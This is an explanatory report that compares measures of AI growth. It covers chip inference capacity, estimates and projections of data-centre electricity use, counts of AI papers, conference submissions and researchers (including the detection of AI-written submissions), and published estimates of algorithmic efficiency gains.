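An H100-equivalent measures only a chip's peak arithmetic speed. It doesn't account for how much memory the chip has, how quickly it can read that memory (its bandwidth) or how quickly it can exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, but Epoch AI counts each as one H100-equivalent. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the B200, but both count as 2.5 H100-equivalents.

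These omissions matter especially for inference. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model's active parameters from memory, which may take longer than the arithmetic. Extra memory lets the chips handle more requests together, so that one reading of the parameters serves several users. Large models have to be spread across many chips, so the links between chips also matter.

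In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index (listed in its *Our latest work*), which compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by arithmetic speed. Epoch AI combined the index with chip sales and found that capacity for agentic inference (running AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6x in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6x.

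At 4.6x a year, agentic inference capacity doubles every 5.5 months. Capacity in H100-equivalents grows 2.6x a year and doubles every 8.7 months. The ratio of the two rates implies that the average H100-equivalent became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. Agentic inference capacity grew almost as fast as training compute, which grows 5x a year, while the same chips counted in H100-equivalents grew much more slowly. The 4.6x rate covers a single year and a single kind of work. For tasks that depend mostly on arithmetic speed, growth would be closer to 2.6x.

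## Estimates of energy use

Every installed chip draws electricity, so energy use is another way to track the growth of AI computing, though a less precise one. Estimates of the world's data centre electricity use in 2025 range from 447 to 788 terawatt-hours (TWh), and nobody meters AI separately. Estimates of its growth are closer together, at 15% to 20% a year, which is far slower than the growth of computing capacity. AI accounts for most of the increase in electricity use.

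### How researchers build up a total

Technology companies disclose too little about their electricity use for anyone to add up a world total from their accounts. Researchers start from equipment instead. They estimate how many servers of each type are running, then calculate

electricity in a year = servers × average power of each × 8,760 hours × overhead

Overhead is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its servers use, so it accounts for cooling and other supporting equipment. Gartner (2026), a market research firm, estimates that servers used 288 TWh in 2025 and that cooling and other infrastructure used 159 TWh, for a total of 447 TWh. The average overhead is then 447 / 288, or 1.55.

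Another method multiplies a data center's power capacity by the average share in use. xAI's Colossus, which needs about 300 megawatts, would use 2.6 TWh a year at full power and 1.8 TWh at an average load of 70%. Outsiders can't easily check the load, which satellite images don't show, so they have to assume it. Gartner reports 104 gigawatts (GW) of power demand for 2025. If that figure means capacity, Gartner's total for energy use implies an average load of 49%, and each percentage point of load changes the total by about 9 TWh.

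Company and grid records provide a check on both methods, but adding up grid connections would overstate consumption. The International Energy Agency (IEA) explains in its 2026 report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* that operators often request larger connections than they need at first and fill their buildings with servers gradually. For a later report, the IEA relied on shipments of AI servers and satellite images of construction, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*.

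### Three totals for 2025

The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's electricity. The Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026) gives 788 TWh, a figure from the data company S&P Global. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) adds that this was 130 TWh more than in 2024.

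| Source | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | 387 TWh | 447 TWh | 15.5% |
| IEA | 415 TWh | 485 TWh | 17% |
| Energy Institute | 658 TWh | 788 TWh | 20% |

Much of the gap between the IEA's and the Energy Institute's estimates comes from cryptocurrency mining, the computing that keeps currencies such as Bitcoin running, which S&P counts and the IEA doesn't. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) puts mining at 150 to 200 TWh, or half to two-thirds of the gap. Without mining, the Energy Institute's total would still be 21% to 32% higher than the IEA's.

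Our World in Data attributes the rest of the gap mainly to differences in method, though neither S&P nor the IEA fully explains its calculations. S&P starts from installed capacity and assumes how heavily operators use it, while the IEA tries to estimate the consumption of servers and cooling more directly. Different assumptions about load could easily produce a gap this large, since raising the average load from 50% to 60% raises the total by a fifth. They could also explain the much smaller gap between the IEA and Gartner.

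Estimates of energy use agree more closely on growth rates than on totals, because an estimate that is 60% too high every year still gives the right percentage growth. Between 2020 and 2025, the IEA's figures grew 12% a year and S&P's grew 14%.

The agreement for 2025 may still be partly luck. If mining used the same 150 to 200 TWh in both 2024 and 2025, all of S&P's increase came from other data centres, whose consumption grew by 26% to 28%, well above the IEA's 17%. But mining's consumption swings widely from year to year, according to Koomey and Masanet's *Understanding AI Energy Use*, so the true growth rate for other data centres could be higher or lower.

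### Why AI's share is hard to isolate

AI often runs in the same buildings as search engines, social media and business software. Analysts can count the electricity used by whole sites that specialise in AI, or by servers that contain AI chips, wherever they are. The two counts only partly overlap, because specialised sites also contain some ordinary servers and some AI servers are in ordinary data centres.

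The IEA estimates that AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, about a third of all data-centre electricity. Gartner estimates that AI servers used 95 TWh that year, excluding cooling and other overhead. Multiplying by Gartner's average overhead factor of 1.55 gives a total of 147 TWh. The lower factors of 1.2 to 1.4 that Epoch AI assumes for large AI sites give 114 to 133 TWh.

The two approaches' estimates differ more for 2024. Koomey and Masanet cite an IEA estimate that AI workloads on specialised servers used about 15% of data-centre electricity that year, or 62 TWh. The IEA's figure of 155 TWh for AI-focused sites in 2025, up 50% from 2024, implies that those sites used about 103 TWh in 2024.

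Chip sales give a rough check on the IEA's figure of 155 TWh. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025. If that stock tripled over the year, the average number operating was about 61% of the final number. At 1.5 kilowatts each, the figure for Colossus, this average stock would have used 96 to 128 TWh over the year if it had run constantly at full power. Actual use was probably lower, because newer chips need less power per H100-equivalent and few chips run at full power all the time. The IEA's figure therefore probably includes a good deal of electricity that AI chips and their cooling did not use.

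Separating training from inference is harder still. Our World in Data thinks inference probably uses most of the electricity, noting that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 0.31 TWh, or 0.2% of the IEA's 155 TWh. That comparison counts only one final training run. Ostrovsky (2026) notes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that AI companies use many times as much computation for experiments and unreleased models. If ten companies each used ten times as much electricity on research as Grok 4's final run took, the total would be 31 TWh, or a fifth of the IEA's figure. Inference would still use the most electricity, but by a smaller margin.

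### How fast AI's power use is growing

Electricity use at AI-focused sites rose 50% in 2025, according to the IEA, while Gartner's estimate for AI servers rose 84%. The rest of the IEA's total grew by only about 6%. AI-focused sites made up a quarter of consumption in 2024, so the overall rate was

0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 6% = 17%

If both rates continued, the overall growth rate would rise to 20% in 2026 only because AI would make up a larger part of the total. Faster growth in data-centre electricity use would therefore not be evidence that AI's electricity use was growing at a faster rate.

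Some AI sites have expanded much faster. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports on the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, which tracks 93 data centres built for AI. Their capacity rose tenfold to 17 GW in the 24 months to September 2026. That is growth of 3.2x a year, or a doubling every seven months.

This rate is a poor guide to AI's total electricity use, because it covers only 93 new sites. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* puts their initial capacity at under 2 GW, and AI also ran in many older data centres at the time. The 17 GW, about a seventh of the world's 120 GW of data-centre capacity, is an estimate of potential capacity, so actual use may be lower. Earlier in 2026 the IEA reported that the capacity of such sites had more than tripled in 18 months, which implies growth of at least 2.1x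 a year.

Press accounts differ on what one figure in the same outlook measures. Asianet Newsable reports that the world's stock of AI servers has grown 18-fold since 2020, while TRT Haber reports 18-fold growth in annual shipments. The difference matters because the stock grows more slowly than shipments during a surge. Neither measure accounts for the rising power of each server. The IEA estimates that the power density of AI servers increased 11-fold between 2020 and 2025.

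The power record for a single system was 13 megawatts in January 2019, at the Summit supercomputer in the United States, and 280 megawatts by early 2025, at Colossus, according to Epoch AI. That is growth of 1.6x a year. The record-holder in November 2026, New Carlisle, has about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware and perhaps 1,240 including cooling. From Colossus to New Carlisle, the record grew 2.2x to 2.4x a year, similar to Epoch AI's trend of 2.3x for recent sites. Growth appears to have sped up, although the early record is for individual supercomputers and the later one is for whole sites.

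| Series | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, all data centres, 2025 (IEA) | 1.17x a year | 53 months |
| Electricity, AI-focused sites, 2025 (IEA) | 1.5x a year | 21 months |
| Electricity, AI servers, 2025 (Gartner) | 1.84x a year | 14 months |
| Power capacity, largest AI site (Epoch AI) | 2.3x a year | 10 months |
| Power capacity, 93 new AI sites (Asianet Newsable) | 3.2x a year | 7 months |

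Estimates that cover a narrower group of data centres show faster growth in energy use. On a chart, computing capacity will therefore match the largest site's power much more closely than it matches the electricity use of all data centres.

### Computing per watt

Power has grown more slowly than computing because newer chips do more work per watt. For the largest single site, computing grows 3.3x a year, doubling every seven months, while power grows 2.3x a year, doubling every ten. These rates imply that computing per watt improves about 1.43x a year, doubling about every 23 months. Epoch AI derives most sites' computing capacity from their power, so this figure is not an independent measurement of efficiency.

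Other estimates of efficiency gains are somewhat lower. According to Koomey and Masanet, the energy efficiency of computers at peak output doubled about every 1.6 years before 2000 (1.54x a year) and every 2.6 years afterwards (1.31x a year). For leading AI supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues found that performance grew 2.5x a year while power needs doubled annually, so efficiency improved 1.25x a year.

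Comparing Summit with Colossus gives an even lower figure. Colossus had over 50 times the performance and about 21.5 times the power, so computing per watt rose only about 2.3-fold in six years, or 1.15x a year. Two machines are too few to overturn a fitted trend, but this comparison uses the performance and power of the same machine at each date, whereas the records for computing and power can come from different sites.

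Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. If efficiency improved by 1.25x to 1.43x a year, the chips' power needs would have grown 2.1x to 2.4x. That is more than Gartner's estimate of 1.84x for AI servers and much more than the IEA's 1.5x for AI-focused sites. Delays in installing chips and the ordinary equipment at AI-focused sites may each explain part of the difference. The energy estimates may also lag behind the construction boom.

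### Why energy use barely grew in the 2010s

Computing has grown quickly before without much increase in electricity use. Koomey and Masanet write that data-centre consumption roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, which prompted the industry to concentrate on efficiency. Consumption grew more slowly from 2005 to 2010 and only slightly from 2010 to 2018.

Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* that data centres ran 6.5 times as many workloads in 2018 as in 2010 but used only 6% more electricity, for a total of about 205 TWh in 2018. Workloads grew 1.26x a year, but the work done per unit of electricity grew 1.25x a year, which almost offset the increase.

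Servers became more efficient, and operators learned to run several workloads on one machine instead of leaving many machines nearly idle. Companies also moved work from small server rooms to large cloud data centres, which need less overhead.

Electricity use stayed flat in the 2010s while computing workloads grew, which is strong evidence that the two don't have to rise in step. Sales of AI computing capacity are now growing 2.5x a year, about twice the growth factor of workloads in the 2010s. Hardware efficiency is improving by perhaps 1.4x a year, which offsets only part of that growth, so power needs rise by about 1.8x a year (2.5 divided by 1.4).

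Some of the earlier savings are also hard to repeat. The ratio of a site's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment cannot fall below 1, and Epoch AI already assumes about 1.2 for some large operators. Lowering it from 1.2 to 1 would be a one-time saving of only 17% of the site's electricity.

AI alone did not end the flat decade in data-centre electricity use. The IEA estimates that this use grew about 12% a year from 2017 to 2024, starting well before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. At that rate, the 2024 total of 415 TWh implies about 188 TWh in 2017, an increase of about 227 TWh. The two IEA-based estimates of AI's electricity use in 2024 are 62 and 103 TWh. Even if AI had used none in 2017, it would account for only 27% to 45% of the increase. In 2025, by contrast, AI-focused sites accounted for about three-quarters of the growth.

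Koomey and Masanet see a possible parallel with the early 2000s. Companies at first bought whatever AI hardware they could get, and shortages have since given them a reason to save energy. But holding AI's electricity use flat while computing grows 2.5x a year would require efficiency to improve at the same rate, far faster than any of the hardware trends above.

### How use can rise while energy per task falls

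The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Better hardware can account for only a small part of this, so most of the saving must come from software, including smaller models and better ways of running them. If simple AI queries replaced every internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, or under 1% of data-centre electricity.

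Total energy use has risen because people give AI systems more work, and the work is more demanding. Google estimates that a typical text query uses 0.24 watt-hours, and Epoch AI estimates about 0.3 for ChatGPT. Ostrovsky gives 0.6 for a free chatbot, but includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. The IEA estimates that a simple request to an AI agent takes about 1.1 watt-hours for the chips alone. An agent that also reasons at length takes around 50.

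A few demanding tasks can outweigh many simple ones. Suppose someone makes ten text queries a day at 0.3 watt-hours each, for a total of 3. If one of the ten becomes a long agent task, the total rises to

9 × 0.3 + 50 = 52.7 watt-hours

If the energy for every kind of task then fell tenfold, the total would still be 5.3 watt-hours, 76% more than at the start. Major AI providers also reported a threefold increase in active users over a year, either publicly or to the IEA's researchers, and revenue rose fivefold.

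Economists have long argued that efficiency can increase consumption by making a service cheaper, an effect called the Jevons paradox. Koomey and Masanet reject it as an explanation for AI's rising energy use. They argue that demand is growing faster than efficiency because a new technology is spreading quickly, and that demand would be growing fast even without the efficiency gains. Yet they also write that AI researchers often used efficiency gains to train larger models, which increased electricity use. Ostrovsky likewise writes that larger models and new customers more than offset the savings from efficiency.

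Total energy use does not show how much of the demand came from efficiency gains, because it would rise either way. Nobody can observe how many people would run long agent tasks if each task still used as much energy as it did last year. This matters for the idea of a common driver, because better chips and software may increase computing and electricity use together if efficiency creates demand, but only slow the growth in electricity use if demand comes from elsewhere.

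### Projections to 2030

Forecasters expect data centres' electricity use to at least double between 2025 and 2030. Both the IEA and Gartner have raised their projections. Their projections since Gartner (2025) are listed below.

| Projection | Total in 2030 | Implied growth from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, November 2025 | 980 TWh | 17% a year |
| IEA, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, 2026 | 950 TWh | 14% a year |
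| Gartner, June 2026 | over 1,200 TWh | over 22% a year |
| IEA, *World Energy Outlook 2026*, November 2026 | 1,000 TWh | 16% a year |

Gartner raised its forecast of energy use in 2030 by more than 220 TWh in seven months, although its estimate for 2025 hardly changed. That increase is larger than the difference between the IEA's latest projection and Gartner's, so the forecasts are too imprecise to confirm or rule out a modest change in trend.

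The IEA's *Key Questions* projection assumes that AI growth will slow sharply. Electricity use at AI-focused sites triples from 155 TWh in 2025 to 465 TWh in 2030. That is growth of 25% a year, half the rate in 2025. If electricity use kept growing 50% a year, it would reach almost 1,180 TWh by 2030, more than the IEA expects for all data centres.

The forecasters also disagree about ordinary computing. Gartner expects conventional servers to use 1.2% more electricity in 2026 and 2.4% more in 2027, so nearly all the growth in its forecast comes from AI servers and cooling. In the IEA's *Key Questions* projection, electricity use at sites that don't specialise in AI rises from 330 to 480 TWh by 2030, which accounts for about a third of the total increase. The later outlook attributes about 75% of the increase to AI.

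The IEA expects slower growth mainly because of physical shortages. New data centres need grid connections, transformers and often gas turbines, and chip-makers are short of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than local grids can supply, and the IEA doesn't expect companies to build them all. Growth also depends on investors, because the largest technology companies can no longer pay for construction entirely from their own funds.

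Building power plants on site avoids some grid delays. However, the IEA calculates that a data centre relying on its own gas generators needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover swings in load and keep the supply reliable. Only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects that the agency tracks in the United States have begun clearing land or building.

Ostrovsky is more optimistic about supply. Electricity costs little compared with AI chips, so companies that can afford the chips can usually outbid others for power or pay for new plants. xAI, for example, brought a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days. If current trends continue, AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 GW by the end of the decade. Even at an average load of 49%, they would use about 430 TWh a year, nearly as much as the IEA's *Key Questions* projects for AI-focused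 sites worldwide.

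## Counts of papers and researchers

Research output has grown more slowly than computing power, though the gap depends on which papers are counted. AI publications in a broad database have doubled about every eight years, papers at leading conferences every three, and AI preprints (papers posted online before peer review) every two. Submissions to one large conference then rose by two-thirds in a single year, partly because language models have made papers easier to write.

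### Databases, preprint categories and conference records

The widest counts come from databases that cover journals, conferences and preprints together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. A program compares each paper's title and abstract with a list of 15,000 computer-science topics, looking for exact matches and related terms, and Stanford HAI counts the papers that it classifies as AI. The total rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024. The growth factor is

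(258 / 102)^(1/11) = 1.088

or a doubling every 8.2 years. Growth in 2024 alone was slower, at 6.3%.

Another method counts preprints by subject category on arXiv, the main preprint server for AI, where authors choose a category for each paper. In *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2020) combined eight categories, including computer vision, language and robotics. They found that the annual number of preprints had grown roughly tenfold every six years up to 2019, which means doubling every 22 months. This probably overstates growth over the whole period. Authors posted fewer than 30 AI preprints a year in the mid-1990s and 33,396 in 2019, an increase of at least 1,100-fold. Tenfold growth every six years would have produced an increase of almost 15,000-fold over 25 years. The figures for the mid-1990s and 2019 imply a doubling time of about two and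 a half years.

*Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022), by Mario Krenn and colleagues, counted papers in only four categories, covering AI in general, machine learning and neural computing. The number posted each month doubled about every 23 months. Leaving out vision, language and robotics therefore seems to make little difference to the growth rate.

Conference records give a narrower count because they cover only papers that passed peer review at chosen venues. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) collected every paper from five leading AI conferences for *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*. The number rose from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024, doubling every three years. The starting figure is low because one of the five, IJCAI, did not take place in 2014. Adding an assumed 400 IJCAI papers to that year's total would lengthen the doubling time to 3.4 years.

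Patents are a separate measure of output. Stanford HAI counts 3,866 AI patents granted worldwide in 2010 and 131,121 in 2024. China's share rose from under 20% to 74% over the past decade, so China accounts for much of the recent growth.

| Series | Period | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications in computer science (Stanford HAI) | 2013–2024 | 1.09x a year | 8.2 years |
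| AI patents granted (Stanford HAI) | 2010–2024 | 1.29x a year | 2.8 years |
| Papers at five leading conferences (Coakley and colleagues) | 2014–2024 | 1.26x a year | 3.0 years |
| AI preprints, eight categories (Tang and colleagues) | to 2019 | 1.47x a year | 1.8 years |
| AI preprints, four categories (*Predicting the Future of AI with AI*) | to 2022 | 1.44x a year | 1.9 years |

### Why the counts grow at different rates

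The number of preprints can grow faster than the amount of research, because researchers may start posting work that they would once have sent only to a journal. If AI papers of all kinds grew 1.09x a year and preprints grew 1.44x, the share of papers posted as preprints would have to grow by 1.44 / 1.09, or 1.32x a year. A share that began at 10% would reach 100% in about eight years, after which preprints could grow no faster than papers overall. The data series behind the two growth rates cover different periods and define AI differently, so changes in posting habits may not explain the whole gap between the rates, but they could explain much of it.

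The leading conferences also account for a larger share of conference publishing than before. According to Stanford HAI, conference papers fell from 36.6% of AI publications in 2013 to 23.8% in 2024, though their number still grew from about 37,000 to 61,000, or 1.05x a year. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied published about 3% of these papers in 2013 and about 20% in 2024. Some recent papers may not yet have a conference listed in the database, which would exaggerate this rise. Even so, the tenfold increase in papers at the five conferences must partly reflect researchers sending more of their work there and the conferences accepting more papers.

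The wide count gives every paper equal weight, so growth in routine work at thousands of small venues can hide a faster rise in the research that AI developers use. None of these series is the correct measure of research output. Their doubling times range from under two years to more than eight, so someone who wants to match research to another curve can choose the series that fits best.

### AI compared with other fields

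Some of the growth in AI papers could come from a general rise in scientific publishing, but computer science has grown much faster than other fields, at least on arXiv. *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (Küll, 2022) reports that arXiv's computer science submissions rose from under 10,000 in 2011 to 60,000 in 2021, and from 10% of all submissions to over a third. The ratio of computer science submissions to all others therefore grew at least 4.5-fold over the decade, or at least 16% a year.

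AI preprints grew even faster, at about twice the pace of computer science submissions as a whole, which doubled at least every 3.9 years in that decade. By 2024, AI made up 41% of the computer science publications in OpenAlex.

ArXiv is an imperfect proxy for science as a whole because fields adopted preprints at different times. Küll notes that databases of peer-reviewed papers also show a rise in computer science, so preprint habits cannot be the only cause of the rise on arXiv.

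### The jump in conference submissions

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) reports that it received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. *ICLR Spike Highlights Academic Saturation*, from the training company AI CERTs, gives 11,672 for 2025. Submissions therefore rose 67% in one year, a rate that would double them every 16 months.

Other conferences grew more slowly or have older totals. The Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) reports 16,092 submissions to CVPR, the main computer vision conference, up 24% on 2025. *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm* (2025), in which the forum user root reposted the official announcement, reports that the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025 and accepted 5,290. CVPR's rise is close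 to the average of 26% a year at the five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. ICLR's much larger rise may therefore be partly due to authors choosing ICLR over other venues.

Accepted papers at ICLR have grown more steadily than submissions. Kommersant's *Кнут, пряник и галлюцинации* (2026) gives 1,573 accepted papers for 2023, and AI CERTs gives 3,704 for 2025, which is growth of 1.53x a year. The 2026 total of 5,355 was 1.45x the previous year's, so growth in accepted papers slowed slightly while submissions surged.

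Accepted papers don't necessarily meet a fixed standard of quality either. A conference that accepts about a quarter of its submissions every year will publish twice as many papers when submissions double, even if the number of good ones hasn't doubled. The computer vision conference's acceptance rate has stayed in the low to mid 20s while its submissions more than doubled in five years.

Submission counts also include the same work more than once, because authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference. If authors resubmitted every rejected paper until a conference accepted it, they would submit each paper an average of 1/p times, where p is the acceptance rate. At ICLR's 2025 rate of 32%, that average is 3.2, and at the 2026 rate of 27.4% it is 3.6. The lower rate would eventually raise submissions by about 16% with no increase in research. Some authors give up after a rejection,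 so the true effect is smaller.

ICLR has limited submissions for 2027, saying that rapid growth has begun to strain its review system. Each author may appear on at most 20 papers, and may submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. If authors do not withdraw papers above either limit, ICLR will choose at random which to reject.

The 20-paper limit affects few people, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026. The limit on new authors matters more. ICLR calculates that about 20% of the 2026 submissions, or roughly 3,900 papers, had no author on its list of reviewers. About 40% of those had authors who submitted several such papers, and those that went to full review were accepted at about half the usual rate.

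Even if all 3,900 were worthless and the 2025 conference received none like them, the other submissions still rose by 34%, so papers from unqualified newcomers can explain at most half of the increase. The limits will make ICLR's 2027 total hard to compare with earlier ones, because a smaller rise could reflect the rules rather than a slowdown in research.

### More research or more text

The count of papers rises whether a language model helps someone finish a real study sooner or produces what ICLR calls "paper-shaped objects" for people who cannot check the claims in them. Conferences have found clear cases of such objects. Many ICLR 2026 submissions cited publications that did not exist, and the organisers rejected every paper in which they confirmed this. ICLR (2025) also described possible cases of authors submitting several slightly different versions of one paper, sometimes with a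 language model's help.

The chairs of a NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view, ran its 2026 submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector, to estimate how common AI-written text is. Pangram splits a paper into passages of about 250 to 350 words and flags each one it rates as likely to contain AI-generated text. It flagged every passage in 273 of 969 papers, or 28.2% (NeurIPS, 2026), although people may have written part of each passage.

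The result depends heavily on the length of the passages. With passages of about 100 words, only 2.16% of papers scored 100%, but this setting misses a lot of AI text. When the chairs tried it on ten ChatGPT-written papers, none scored 100%, although seven scored at least 90%. Of the real submissions, 12.7% scored at least 90% with the shorter passages. The chairs rejected 178 papers outright and asked authors to show that another 123 had followed the track's rules on AI use.

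Position papers are an unusual sample, so the chairs also tested papers from the NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations, using the longer passages.

| NeurIPS track | Score of at least 50% | Score of at least 90% | Score of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position papers, 2025 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| Position papers, 2026 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| Datasets, 2025 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Datasets and evaluations, 2026 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |

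AI writing increased greatly on both tracks, but far fewer of the dataset papers were flagged throughout. False alarms are unlikely to explain the rise. The chairs ran the same detector on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT's release, and none scored 50% or more.

These tests assess whether a model wrote the text, and a researcher who ran a genuine experiment may still have a model write it up. The same detector had earlier classed 1% of the papers accepted for ICLR 2026 as AI-generated, or about 54 papers, while the number accepted rose by 1,651. Wholly AI-written papers therefore explain little of the growth in accepted papers, but partial AI help could explain more.

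*The rising tide pt1* (2026), a blog post on quantum physics, finds that preprints in that field began rising sharply after 2024, as did abstracts that a detector marks as fully AI-written. The timing does not prove that AI caused the increase. But if fields with no special link to AI are also producing more papers, the recent jump in AI submissions is weaker evidence that AI research itself has sped up.

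### Who admits to using AI, and how much it adds

Authors' acknowledgements give some idea of what AI contributed to their papers. The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged AI use had risen to a quarter by August 2026, but only 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution, according to Epoch AI. In biology, 17% of preprints acknowledged using a language model.

A rise in acknowledgements may partly reflect more authors mentioning their tools rather than more authors using them. Acknowledgements probably leave out many users. Nature's *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026) refers to papers published in December and archived in PubMed, a medical database. The biology preprints are a different group of papers, but the gap between 17% and 90% is probably too large for that difference alone to explain.

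Neither figure shows how many extra papers exist because of AI. Suppose that a share s of papers comes from authors who use AI, and that AI lets them write b more papers for each one they would have written anyway. The share of all papers that would not otherwise exist is then

s × b / (1 + b)

If AI users write 50% more papers than they would without AI, and their papers make up 25% of the total, then about 8% of all papers exist only because of AI, and total output is 9% higher. If their papers make up 90% of the total, those figures are 30% and 43%. The 50% is an assumption. To estimate it, researchers would have to follow the same authors before and after they adopted language models and compare them with similar authors who did not. Even that comparison could mislead, because people who are about to write more papers may be quicker to adopt the models.

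At least before 2024, the growth in papers seems to have reflected more than extra text. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of experimental papers with both code and data available rose from 11% to 64% between 2014 and 2024. They estimate that the number of papers whose results others could reproduce grew nearly 24-fold, from 305 to 7,265, while the number of papers grew tenfold. The estimate is rough because it relies on success rates from 22 attempted reproductions and assumes that those rates stayed the same. It also doesn't measure whether the results were important. Still, extra text alone would be unlikely to produce such a rise in shared code.

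### Growth in the number of researchers

If the number of authors grows as fast as the number of papers, more people can explain the growth without anyone working faster. This seems to have been the case in 2019. Tang and colleagues identified 157,856 people who had written AI preprints on arXiv since 1993, of whom 46,097 were new that year. The cumulative number of authors therefore grew by

46,097 / (157,856 − 46,097) = 41%

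The 33,396 preprints posted in 2019 raised the cumulative number of papers by 40%, almost exactly as much as the cumulative number of authors grew. The author total includes people who wrote one paper and left the field, so it is not a count of active researchers. The similar growth in papers and authors suggests that new authors, rather than higher output from each author, drove the growth in papers shortly before language models came into wide use.

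Conference attendance shows a similar trend over a longer period. NeurIPS had 2,581 attendees in 2014 (NeurIPS, 2025) and about 26,400 in 2025 (Stanford HAI). Attendance grew 1.24x a year, doubling every 3.3 years, which is close to the three-year doubling time for papers at the five leading conferences. It is a loose measure of the workforce because it includes online attendees and visitors who do no research.

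Direct counts of researchers are less useful for measuring growth. Stanford HAI's counts of AI authors and inventors in 21 countries in 2025 add up to about 523,000, including 220,520 in the United States. The data leave out China, which publishes the most AI papers, and a total for one year cannot give a growth rate.

Newcomers also make reviewing harder to scale. For its 2026 conference, ICLR needed 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, more than four each. If a field grows mainly by adding beginners, it will have too few experienced reviewers even if each person writes no more papers than before. ICLR says that much of the growth in machine learning papers came before AI tools could do a significant part of the research, and the numbers for 2019 support this.

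### Research that developers do not publish

Publication counts miss a growing part of the work that matters most for new AI models. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, but wrote only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024. The number of company papers among each year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. The exact size of this fall is uncertain because citations take time to build up and the counts are small. Since the list always has 100 papers, it can show a shift between companies and universities but not growth in important research.

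Developers have become less open about their models. In 2025, they released 80 of the 95 notable models without the training code.

If research inside these companies has grown faster than research at universities, paper counts understate total growth. The error changes over time, because a company that stops publishing reduces the count even if it hires more researchers. Growth in papers could therefore slow while research speeds up. It could also rise because of AI-written text while research stays level. Outsiders can learn more about research at closed laboratories from its results than from paper counts, for example by measuring how much less computation newer methods need to reach the same performance.

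## Measured gains in algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures what research achieved, while paper counts treat every paper alike. It improves when better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method matches last year's best result with a third of the computation, the gain is 3x, regardless of how many papers describe it. AI-written text doesn't inflate this measure, and companies that stop publishing still contribute to it as long as outsiders can test their models and estimate the computation used to train them.

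Unfortunately, the gain is hard to measure. Published estimates run from under 3x a year to about 60x.

### What a gain of 3x a year means

Suppose that reaching a certain test score took 9 units of training compute two years ago and takes 1 unit now. The yearly gain is

(9 / 1)^(1/2) = 3x

and the computation needed halves every 0.693 / ln 3 = 0.63 years, or 7.6 months.

A developer could also keep using 9 units and get a better model. If the saving is the same at every scale, the old methods would have needed 9 × 9 = 81 units to match it. Researchers call those 81 units effective compute, which is actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the result as equivalent to having more hardware. However, the saving may vary with scale, since experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found larger gains at larger scales.

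The most direct way to measure efficiency gains is to retrain models and compare them. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition and found that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computation after seven years. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) gives the doubling time for this efficiency gain as 16 months, or 1.7x a year. Retraining large language models would cost too much, so researchers have to rely on results that developers have already reported.

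### Adding time to a scaling law

A scaling law is an equation that relates a model's performance to its size and training data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, began with a standard one:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became, and the other letters are constants.

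A model with N parameters and D training tokens, published t years after the starting date, counts as if it had N × e^(nt) parameters and D × e^(dt) tokens, where n and d are the yearly rates at which better methods increase effective parameters and effective data. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so better methods increase effective compute at the rate n + d. If they doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

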